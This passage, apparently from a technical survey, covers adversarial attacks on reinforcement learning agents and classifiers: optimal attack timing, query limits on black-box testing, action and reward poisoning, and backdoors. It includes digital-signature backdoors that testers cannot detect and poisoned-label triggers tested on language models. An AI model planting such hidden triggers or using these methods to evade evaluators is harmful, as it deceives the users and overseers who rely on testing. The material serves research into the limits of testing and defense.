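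Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, solved a version with two attackers and two victims, who moved among three locations for five steps. They included each attacker's unspent budget in the state and worked backwards in the same way. Under the optimal attack, the victims earned about 51% of their normal reward and about 61% of what they earned under a random attack, so the random attack did only about a third as much damage. Lu and colleagues also considered budgets that refill at every step. The attackers then have no reason to save and only have to divide each step's budget among the victims.

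An exact solution can also show when a larger budget stops helping the attacker. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) considers an attacker who has a limited budget for confusing the victim about which of two sets of rules governs its surroundings. In one small example, the greatest possible damage rose with the budget up to 0.711, then levelled off at about 44% of the victim's highest value without an attack.

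### When the best timing is a simple rule

Sometimes the optimal policy is simple enough to state in one sentence. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating* (Kriouile, Assaad and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who jams the radio link between a sensor and a monitor. The age of the monitor's information rises by 1 whenever an update fails to arrive and drops to 0 when one arrives. The attacker wants the age to be high but incurs a penalty λ for each jamming attempt.

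Kriouile and colleagues prove that the attacker should wait until the age reaches a threshold and then jam at every step until an update gets through. Jamming is worth more when the age is high because a successful update would then reduce it more. They also give an efficient way to calculate the threshold.

Suppose an update normally gets through 80% of the time, a jamming attempt works 50% of the time, and each attempt costs 1.5. Their model then gives these long-run averages:

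| Rule | Average age | Share of steps with jamming | Age minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never jam | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.67 | 50% | −0.08 |
| Always jam | 1.50 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Jam when the age is at least 1 | 0.83 | 33% | 0.33 |
| Jam when the age is at least 2 | 0.42 | 8% | 0.31 |

A threshold of 1 is optimal here, and random jamming is worse than doing nothing. If the cost rises to 2, the best threshold becomes 2. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Partially-Observable Real-Time Monitoring Systems* (2024) proves that a threshold rule is also optimal in a related, partly observable system.

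This works because a single number determines how much an attack is worth. Most games have no such number, so there is no similar proof for a threshold rule that uses a convenient score instead.

### Why this rarely helps a tester

Most agents outside textbooks have more than 1,000 states. A grey-scale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^16,992 different values, and a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4,699. With this many states, a guarantee that the computation takes time polynomial in the number of states is of very little practical use.

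Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already run into this problem. They described the attack as a decision process four years before McMahan and colleagues, though only for forged observations. The attacker's action is the false state s̃ that it shows the victim, and the next state follows the probabilities

P̄(s, s̃, s′) = Σ π(a | s̃) · P(s, a, s′)

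summed over the victim's actions a. The attacker may have about as many actions as there are states, and Russo and Proutiere call the problem intractable outside toy examples. For Pong, they reduced the image to four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle. That took knowledge of what matters in Pong, and nobody has a comparable list of four numbers for a web page or a street scene.

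Memory enlarges the problem in the same way. McMahan and colleagues extend their result to victims that remember a limited history, but the running time is polynomial in the size of a table listing the victim's response to every possible history. For the parity victim from the previous section, that table has about a million histories for a 20-bit string and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit string, even though the victim's program is only a few lines long, so the result doesn't contradict the hardness proof.

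The recursion also needs a model of the surroundings, meaning P and R for every state and action, which an attacker testing a deployed agent usually lacks. Learning P and R by practice helps only if there are few enough states to visit. An attacker that can't see the true state faces a problem with incomplete observations, like the defender whose task was NP-hard.

There is one exception for large state spaces. McMahan and colleagues prove that if the victim's policy and the environment's rules are both linear in a modest number of known features, the attacker's process is linear too, with at most one extra dimension. The difficulty of computing the attack then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Splitting the step into four moves preserves the linear form, whereas Russo and Proutiere's formula loses it by multiplying π by P. Deep neural networks are not linear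 in this sense.

Russo and Proutiere instead trained a neural network to attack. It outperformed gradient-based attacks in their tests, but training does not guarantee that its attack is close to optimal.

They also proved a limit on the damage that any attack can do, which a tester could in principle use without finding the best attack. Let α be the most that a permitted forgery can shift the victim's action probabilities, measured as the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. If rewards lie between −R and R, and V is the largest value (in size) that the victim's policy has in any state, the damage is at most

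2α(R + γV) / (1 − γ).

For a victim that earns 1 point at every step with γ = 0.99, V is 100 and the limit is 20,000α. If no forgery can shift the probabilities by more than 0.001, the victim loses at most 20 of its 100 points. At 0.005 the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative because the victim can't lose more than that anyway. For a victim that always picks its top-ranked action, α = 1 as soon as one forgery changes that choice.

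### Short cycles against a victim with limited memory

A victim that learns during the game is easier to exploit if it forgets old moves. In the prime-number game, no short repeating pattern came close to the best attack because the victim tallied every move since the start. Ahmadi and colleagues show that short patterns are enough when a count-based learner considers only the attacker's last m moves.

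The method builds a graph with one node for every possible sequence of m moves. Each move takes the attacker from one node to the next and earns a known payoff. In a long game, the attacker wants the loop with the highest average payoff, which a standard 1970s algorithm by Richard Karp finds. With k actions there are k^m nodes, so the best loop has at most k^m moves. Repeating it earns a total within a fixed amount of the optimum, however long the game lasts.

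The game in which the greedy attacker always played b shows how much the length of memory matters. Playing b earned the attacker 100 if the victim played right and 1 if it played left, while playing a earned nothing.

| Victim remembers | Best cycle | Average payoff of the best cycle | Average payoff of alternating a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last move | a, b | 50 | 50 |
| The last two moves | a, a, b | 33.3 | 0.5 |

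The second victim remembers two moves and plays right only after seeing *a* twice in a row. An attacker who alternates between *a* and *b* never gives it that history again after the opening, so alternating, which was best against the first victim, does worse against this one than always playing *b*.

With 5 actions and a memory of 10 moves, the map has about 9.8 million points, and the running time grows roughly as the square of the number of points. For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues divide the game into blocks of m rounds. The victim's moves in a block depend only on the attacker's moves in that block and the one before, so the attacker can use one block to prepare the victim and the next to collect the payoff. If payoffs are never negative, either the odd blocks or the even blocks contain at least half of the best possible total, so this method guarantees at least half. Its running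 time is polynomial in m when the number of actions is fixed.

An attacker can even compute the exact optimum against a victim with unlimited memory if the game has few actions. A count-based learner ignores the order of past moves, so the attacker only needs to store the best payoff for each possible tally of those moves. Three actions and 1,000 rounds give about 168 million tallies, which is manageable, but seven actions and 40,000 rounds, as in the largest prime-number game above, give about 3 × 10²⁸, which is too many to store. This is consistent with the NP-hardness proof for these learners, because that proof uses games in which the number of actions grows.

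If the attacker knows only that the victim uses one of several rules, it can prepare a sequence of actions for each rule and test which sequence earns the most reward. Ahmadi and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, where the reward from each option must be learned by trying it, and apply a standard algorithm. This guarantees the attacker half of the best possible total reward, minus a loss that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. Their proof requires a "blank" action that gives both players zero reward and lets the attacker clear the victim's memory.

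### Opponents with known biases

Some victims are so predictable that an attacker can beat them without seeing the score. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers games like rock-paper-scissors, in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one. The victim knows which action beats which, but the attacker doesn't and sees only the victim's moves.

The simplest victim always plays whatever beats the attacker's last move. The attacker can learn the rules of the game from this victim by playing each action once and noting the reply. If the victim plays paper after rock, then paper beats rock. After that, an attacker that has just played rock knows the victim will play paper next, so it plays scissors, which it has learned beats paper.

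Blum and Dutz prove similar guarantees for other habits.

| Victim's habit | Rounds the attacker may fail to win, with n actions | With 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the attacker's last move | n + 1 | 11 |
| Beats the attacker's least-used move, as if it were "due" | 3n − 1 | 29 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss or tie | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 181 |
| Plays what would have scored best against all past moves | (3ⁿ + 1)/2, plus later prediction errors | 29,525, plus later prediction errors |

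The victim in the last row learns by ERM, and even roughly approximating the best attack on ERM is NP-hard in general. The two results are compatible because the hardness proof depends on one enormous prize in a short game, whereas here every win counts the same and the guarantee is meaningful only after a number of rounds exponential in n. If the victim uses only a limited number of past rounds, the number of lost or tied rounds becomes polynomial.

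An attacker can't always learn to beat a predictable victim. A victim that always plays the same action reveals nothing about what beats it. Blum and Dutz also describe two victims that no attacker can tell apart. One plays the best reply to the last move in rock-paper-scissors, and the other plays the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed. They make identical moves, but any move that wins against one loses against the other, so an attacker who doesn't know which one it faces can't guarantee an average above zero.

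### Steering a victim that is still learning

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker that can replace a victim's action with another before it takes effect, while the victim is training. The attacker wants the victim to learn a particular target policy, but starts with no knowledge of the environment or the victim's learning algorithm.

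When the victim picks the target action, the attacker leaves it alone. When the victim picks any other action in a run of H steps, the attacker replaces it with the target action with probability 1 − 1/H, and otherwise with the action that might be worst, judging by the rewards so far. To the victim, every non-target action then seems to produce a mixture of the target action's results and something worse. A victim that learns well therefore settles on the target policy, and the attacker needs to change its actions less and less often.

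The proof uses the victim's regret, the reward it loses while learning. In a simpler version, the attacker knows the environment and substitutes the worst action whenever the victim departs from the target policy. Each departure then reduces the victim's reward by at least Δ, the smallest gap between following the target policy and taking the worst action for one step. If the victim's total regret is at most 1,000 and Δ is 0.5, the victim departs from the target at most 2,000 times on average, and the attacker intervenes no more often than that.

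An attacker without this knowledge also has to find out which actions are bad. Liu and Lai's bound for this case includes the extra term

307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p) / Δ²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4p. The term grows only with the logarithm of T, but it starts out enormous. Liu and Lai tested the attack with 10 states, 5 actions and runs of 10 steps, for 10 billion steps in total. Average rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δ was at most 0.6. The extra term then exceeds 12 billion interventions, more than the number of steps in the experiment. The measured number of interventions grew only logarithmically and nearly matched that of an attacker with full knowledge of the surroundings, so the attack worked far better than its guarantee.

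The guarantee also limits how much tampering the attack needs, not how much damage it does. The attacker can make the target look best only if some other action is worse, so the proof excludes target policies that already take the worst action in some state, including the most damaging policy. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) shows that in some games with several learning agents, an attacker who changes only actions or only rewards can't succeed with little tampering, even with full knowledge. Changing both works without that knowledge if the agents learn well and the attacker has a target policy in mind, and the average tampering per step becomes negligible.

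Both papers assume few enough states for the attacker to list in a table. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies victims that are deep neural networks. An optimal attacker would first have to predict which policy the network will learn under each attack, so the paper aims for attacks that do serious harm on a small budget rather than optimal or near-optimal ones.

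## How many queries an attacker may need

An attack can require a lot of computing, as in most of the hardness proofs above, or a lot of queries to the victim. An attacker can rent more computing power, but only the victim can answer the queries, and its owner may charge for them, limit them or notice an unusual number of them.

### A combination lock

Suppose a victim receives n binary inputs, one per step, and fails only after one exact sequence of them. The attacker knows this but not the sequence. Each unsuccessful try rules out only the sequence tried, so finding the right one takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries on average. Fortnow and Whang's automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma worked this way.

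| Steps | Possible sequences | Average number of tries | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 500 | half a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | 9 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 18 million years |

A faster computer wouldn't shorten the search. With the parity victim, by contrast, the attacker could easily collect enough information, but nobody knows an efficient way to use it.

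The lock takes a long time to open because each reply carries little information. Suppose the victim instead showed how many steps were right before the first mistake, perhaps by replying more slowly. The attacker could then correct one step per try, and a 20-step lock would take at most 21 tries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found a similar relationship in seven language models: the number of queries an adaptive attack needed was inversely proportional to the information in each reply.

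### Failures that random testing misses

Most testers don't know what kind of failure they are looking for, so they try a sample of inputs. If a fraction ε of inputs makes the victim fail, random testing takes 1/ε queries on average to find the first failure. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that, with a failure rate of one in 1,000, a tester needs 1,000 queries on average, 2,996 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and 4,606 for 99%. So a tester who sees no failure in 3,000 random queries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

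Choosing each query based on earlier replies doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the failures with a random hash function, so every new input has the same chance ε of causing one, whatever the attacker has already seen. The chance that m queries find a failure is then at most mε. For 100 queries at a failure rate of one in 1,000, that is at most 10%. If failures cluster, attackers can do better by searching near the first one they find.

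The test inputs may also differ from those the victim receives in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and used by someone who drives only in a snowy region. Suppose snow makes up 0.1% of the test data and all of the owner's driving, and that a bad car always fails in snow while a good car never does. About 90% of the time, 100 random test queries include no snow, and the two cars have identical test records. Srivastava's bound implies that any estimate of the car's failure rate for this owner from 100 such queries is wrong by more than 22 percentage points on average for at least one of the two cars.

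### Counting queries when computing is free

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) separate the number of queries an attack needs from the computation it needs by giving the attacker unlimited computing power. The target is a two-class classifier trained on a random set of examples. The attacker knows the task, the distribution of inputs and the training method, but not the training set. It sends up to q queries, each of which may depend on earlier replies, and then commits to a rule that shifts every input by at most a fixed distance.

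The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q that lets some attacker, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training set, reach at least half the error rate that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. For example, if an attacker who knew the classifier exactly could make it get 40% of inputs wrong, the attacker with q queries has to reach at least 20%. This measure is only interesting if the training set is secret, because an attacker who knew it could rerun a deterministic training method and get the exact classifier without any queries.

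Their lower bound comes from counting. Each reply has two possible values, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different records, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose no single rule works against more than a fraction P of the classifiers that training could have produced. All the attacker's rules together then work against at most a fraction 2^q · P of them, so a 99% chance of success requires

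q ≥ log₂(0.99 / P).

If P is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. P is small when training can produce many different decision boundaries (the lines or surfaces between the two classes) and each boundary requires a different attack. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy.

Głuch and Urbanke illustrate this with inputs that lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example. Its boundary at any point depends on a few nearby examples, so queries in one place give almost no information about the boundary elsewhere. They prove that the number of queries needed to do a certain fraction of the greatest possible damage grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples.

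A linear classifier separates the segments with one straight line, which an attacker can determine by finding two points on it. Binary search finds each point by halving the remaining interval with each query. Ten queries locate a point to within about a thousandth of the starting interval, so about 20 queries are enough to find the line with that precision, however large the training set was. A classifier with low query complexity can still be robust. If the line runs exactly midway between the segments, small shifts can't change any answer, so no damaging attack exists.

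The counting bound can also be far too low, because it is calculated as if every reply carried as much information as a yes-or-no answer can. For the 20-step lock, the bound is 20 queries, but an attacker needs about 1,038,000 queries for a 99% chance of opening it.

Głuch and Urbanke also discuss an earlier experiment in which a network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The researchers who ran it estimated that the network misclassified about one point in 10²⁰, so random testing would almost never find an error. Yet shifting the points by about 0.18 was enough to make it misclassify half of them. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes roughly 500² (250,000) numbers to describe, and Głuch and Urbanke expect an attack to be possible with on the order of that many queries. For a simplified version of the problem,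 they prove that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Proving that no attack exists can take more queries than finding one. If a tester knows that a classifier splits a line at a single threshold, querying both ends of the permitted range around an input shows whether any shift can change the answer. But if the classifier could give a different answer at just one point, anywhere in the range, no finite number of queries could rule that out. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) proves that for some simple classes of classifier, no finite number of queries is enough to certify robustness.

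These results concern classifiers, which give one answer per input. An agent with a memory can respond differently to the same observation depending on what came before, and a tester may need a long run to reach the situation they want to test. The counting argument would still work for an agent, since q replies with k possible values each give k^q possible records. But the bounds for particular classifiers don't apply to agents, because the damage to an agent depends on the whole run.

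### Triggers hidden behind a digital signature

A malicious trainer can deliberately build a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, into a model. An input that activates the backdoor is called a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

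Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version. The trainer divides the input's entries into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The network checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative entries. If all n results match the secret bits, the network replaces its normal answer with one that depends on the sign of a chosen entry. Someone who knows the bits can get any answer by flipping the signs of at most n + 1 entries. An attacker limited to queries has to find the right combination of bits among 2^n possibilities, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest 2,048 as a possible value of n. However, anyone who can read the network can also read the secret bits.

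The main construction uses a digital signature instead. A signer has a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. The signing key makes it easy to calculate a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but can't feasibly produce one. The backdoored model treats its input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a block σ as long as a signature. Its output is

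- the answer selected by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y);
- the original classifier's answer, otherwise.

To change the answer for any input, the trainer sets y, computes the signature and writes it into σ. The change can be tiny. An 84-by-84 grey-scale image has 7,056 pixels, so a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest-order bits of about 7% of them, changing each by at most one shade out of 256. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a backdoor like this for image classifiers by running a signature checker alongside the network.

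Almost every input to the backdoored model therefore has a close neighbour that produces the wrong answer, but a tester without the signing key can't feasibly find one. The backdoored and original models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time tester can tell the two models apart by queries, except with negligible probability. A feasible query attack therefore does no better against the backdoored model than against the original, even though the optimal attack can change almost any answer.

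The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Cryptographers can build unforgeable signatures from any one-way function. Like the hardness of parity with noise, this assumption would fail if P equalled NP, and it might fail even if P differs from NP. If someone broke one signature scheme, models that use it would lose their protection, but the theorem would still hold as long as some secure scheme exists.

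The construction also works for a finished agent without memory, because its policy is a classifier that maps observations to actions. This is consistent with the earlier result that an attacker can learn the optimal attack on such an agent in a number of runs that is polynomial in the number of possible observations. The number of possible observations itself doubles with every extra input bit.

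Reading the weights could expose the signature checker, though not the signing key. Other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works with any training method if the trainer then scrambles the network using indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires stronger assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes another, for a class of networks with a random first layer, that makes distant inputs produce almost the same output.

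An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions meant to withstand inspection of the weights, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. An attacker with the weights and unlimited computing power could also find Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor by exhaustive search, without querying the victim.

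### Triggers taught through poisoned labels

Goldwasser and colleagues' trainer builds the signature checker into the model. Many other attackers add training examples whose labels teach the model to misbehave on triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who relies only on such labels can't get the same protection.

If training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule in a model, the same training is a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many examples, drawn in the same way, can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn.

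Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if dividing this sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the accuracies were as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

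| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's reconstruction, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised most of its training examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs, so the defender had no general rule to reconstruct.

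Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a representative set of labelled triggers. A tester with only black-box access can label any input by checking whether the victim misbehaves on it, but has to find the triggers first. If one random input in a million is a trigger, collecting 10,000 triggers takes about 10 billion queries. A defender may have examples from past incidents, or may use the weights to search for likely triggers. Kaneko tried such a search on triggers that required every string in a set to appear in the input. With one or two strings in the set, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

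### What a surrogate can replace

An attacker can save queries by training a surrogate model on the victim's replies. The attacker can then test millions of changes on the surrogate without querying the victim, and try the successful ones on the victim, though they may not transfer.

Głuch and Urbanke had surrogate attacks in mind when they required the attacker to commit to a rule after its last query, so their lower bound applies to these attacks too. A surrogate can help the attacker make better use of the victim's replies, but it can't supply information about the victim that the replies don't contain.

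Transfer often works, as it did in Inkawhich and colleagues' Atari experiments. But a surrogate can match the victim on almost every input and still fail to predict when the victim fails. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate on 10,000 random sequences from the 20-step lock. The chance that they include the fatal sequence is less than 1%. If they don't, the surrogate will probably learn that the victim never fails, which is correct for all of the 1,048,576 sequences except the one the attacker needs.

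Ngo and colleagues note that an attacker can clone a model from its predictions unless the owner limits queries. But if the model has a signature backdoor, a clone trained on ordinary predictions has no signature checker, so studying it wouldn't reveal the trigger. An attack on an agent can also push it into situations that seldom occur in normal play, where the clone has had few examples to imitate.

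One more query or run is usually enough to check whether an attack that fools the surrogate also works on the victim. Weaknesses that only the victim has are much harder to find, because work on the surrogate cannot reveal them. A tester who relies only on a surrogate may therefore conclude that the victim is safer than it is.

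## Experiments on when to attack a single agent

In most experiments on timing, researchers take a trained agent, usually a neural network that plays Atari games or drives a simulated car, and let an attacker slightly alter some of its observations. They then compare the agent's score under attack with its normal score. A timing rule determines only when to attack, so the attacker also needs a way to choose what to change. Most of these researchers use the agent's weights to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Their attacks therefore need white-box access even when the timing rule uses only the time step.

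### Every step, or every n-th step

Early experiments attacked the agent at every step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) did this in four Atari games, with agents trained by three methods: DQN, A3C and TRPO. DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action, called its Q-value, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. A3C and TRPO train a network to output a probability for each action. All the agents were vulnerable, though those trained with TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the agent's preferred action less likely.

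More attacks don't always do more damage. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent walks through a grid with a reward of 1 in one cell and −1 in another. The best and worst routes share a cell, and both move right from it. An attacker who disturbs the agent in that cell makes it less likely to reach the −1, so it would be better not to attack there. In the paper's other example, choosing when to attack isn't enough, because the disturbance pushes the agent in a direction that doesn't lead to the worst outcome. Both examples concern untargeted attacks, in which the attacker makes the agent change its action but doesn't choose the new one.

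The next simplest rule is to attack every n-th step. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tried this on an A3C agent playing Pong. Attacking every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per game, did little harm. Calculating a new perturbation every tenth frame and also adding it to the frames in between worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame. This method saves computation but still alters every frame.

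A fixed schedule can matter more when the victim has a memory. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-type agents, which carry an internal estimate of the state from one step to the next and use a learned model to predict what will happen. The following scores are for one of them, R2-Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks. The attack tries to lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. Each score is an average over several perturbation strengths, and the highest possible score is 1.

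| Frames attacked | Score under the attack | Score under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| First half of the run | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Second half of the run | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Every 2nd | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Every 4th | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Attacking every fourth frame instead of every second halves the number of attacks but removes about three-quarters of the damage beyond what random noise causes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to frequent clean frames, which let the agent correct its internal estimate before errors build up. *CIVA* (2026) describes the same difficulty for attacks that treat each frame separately, whose effects do not easily accumulate over a long run against agents with this kind of memory.

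Attacking frames in the first half of the run did more harm than attacking the same number in the second half. Early errors stay in the agent's memory and have more of the run left to affect. *ANNIE* (2025), which studies robots that follow instructions using camera images, uses this in its timing rule. The attacker perturbs frames often at the start of a movement, to set its direction, and skips more and more frames as the movement nears completion. The irregular spacing is also meant to make the attack harder to trace than one that hits every third frame, for example.

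### Waiting for a high value

An A3C agent has a value function V(s), its own estimate of the reward it will collect from state s onwards. Kos and Song's other rule was to attack only when

V(s) > threshold.

Kos and Song reasoned that a high value means the agent is about to score, so a mistake then should do more harm. With a threshold of 1.4 in Pong, their rule led to attacks on about 120 frames per game. Attacking every tenth frame used almost the same number but was much less effective, so the difference came from timing. They tested this on only one game and one training method.

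A high value indicates that reward is near, but not that the next action will determine whether the agent gets it. When the ball in Pong has already passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is about to win a point whatever it does. A good value function should be high at that moment, but an attack would be wasted.

### Waiting for a strong preference

Another rule from the same year uses the victim's choice between actions. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined the victim's preference in state s as the difference between its most and least likely actions:

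c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker acts when c(s) is at least a threshold β. A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues turned its Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). They set T to 1.

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action only when its choice matters. In Pong, an agent has little preference while the ball is far away, but strongly prefers one direction when the ball is about to reach its paddle. At such moments, they perturbed the image so that the agent would pick its least preferred action. They tested this attack on agents trained with DQN and A3C on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

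The threshold β controls the number of attacks only indirectly. An attacker who may act 20 times has to guess which β will select about 20 steps, and each attack can change which states come later. The attacker runs out of attacks early if β is too low and leaves some unused if it is too high.

### When confidence and cost come apart

Suppose a delivery robot can move in four directions and always takes the one it gives the highest probability. It has driven through a wide corridor thousands of times and gives a very high probability to going straight ahead there. If it makes a wrong move in the corridor, it loses 1 point, because it corrects its course at the next step. The robot rarely reached one of the junctions in training, so its four probabilities there are almost equal. But the least likely direction at that junction leads to a staircase, and the robot loses 50 points if it falls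 down the stairs.

| | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20 |
| Preference | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Cost of the least likely action | 1 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule attacks in the corridor but not at the junction. An attacker with only one attack then does 1 point of damage instead of 50, so the rule's regret is 49. The probabilities show how strongly the trained robot prefers one action, not how much damage a mistake would do.

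In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report a similar result from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They plotted the preference score along a stretch of track. The score tended to be high enough to trigger an attack while the car was going straight, between steps 65 and 95, but the car was easiest to crash near a corner, between steps 105 and 135. They explain that the driver earns more reward on the straight, so its preference is strong there even though a mistake does little harm.

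Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some papers use almost the reverse rule and attack only when the variance of the victim's Q-values is low, so that the attack is harder to notice. If the robot's probabilities came from Q-values through a softmax with T = 1, the variance would be 2.97 in the corridor and 0.03 at the junction. The rule would pick the junction, which is the right choice in this example, but in Pong it would favour moments when the ball is far away.

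The preference rule can fail even if the victim plays perfectly. *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) shows this with a three-move game. The victim goes left or right on each move and gets a reward at the end, with a discount factor of 0.9. The attacker can reverse two of the three moves. Without an attack, the victim goes left three times and earns 1.

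If the attacker uses either the value rule or the preference rule, the victim's estimates along the way are:

| Move | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Highest value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Both rules pick moves 2 and 3, and the victim ends with −1. The best attack reverses moves 1 and 3. The first reversal sends the victim right, and the victim then chooses to go right again because it expects to earn 1 on that side. The attacker then reverses the victim's last move, and the victim gets −10.

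Neither rule picks the first move, because the victim's two options there look equally good. Q-values are calculated as if the victim will choose freely from then on, so the −10 doesn't affect them. The exact timing recursion would pick the right moves, because it includes the attacks still to come.

### Predicting the damage

Sun and colleagues' critical point attack tries to predict the consequences of an attack directly. The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action. At each step t, it then does the following:

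1. It predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim acts normally.
2. It considers every way of forcing the victim's next N actions and predicts the state M steps ahead for each.
3. It compares the two predictions using a function T(s) that measures how much danger the victim is in.

The attacker acts if, for some sequence of forced actions,

| T(s′ₜ₊ₘ) − T(sₜ₊ₘ) | > Δ

where s′ is the predicted state after the attack, s is the predicted state without it, and Δ is a threshold.

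In TORCS, T(s) was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker looked three steps ahead and compared 200 steering angles for a single forced action. It predicted correctly in 81.5% of cases whether an attack would make the car crash. In Pong and Breakout, T(s) combined the distance between the ball and the paddle with the probability that the ball was heading for the agent's side. The attacker forced two actions in a row in these games.

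| Game | Steps attacked, critical point attack | Steps attacked, preference rule, for a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | about 80 of 400 |

The preference rule did far better in the two Atari games than in TORCS. Six steps in Pong were about 9% of the total, and five in Breakout were 4.5%, both well below the 25% average that Lin and colleagues found across their five games. The two scores also rose and fell at similar times in Pong and Breakout. The large difference in TORCS came from the straight stretches, where confidence was a poor indicator of danger.

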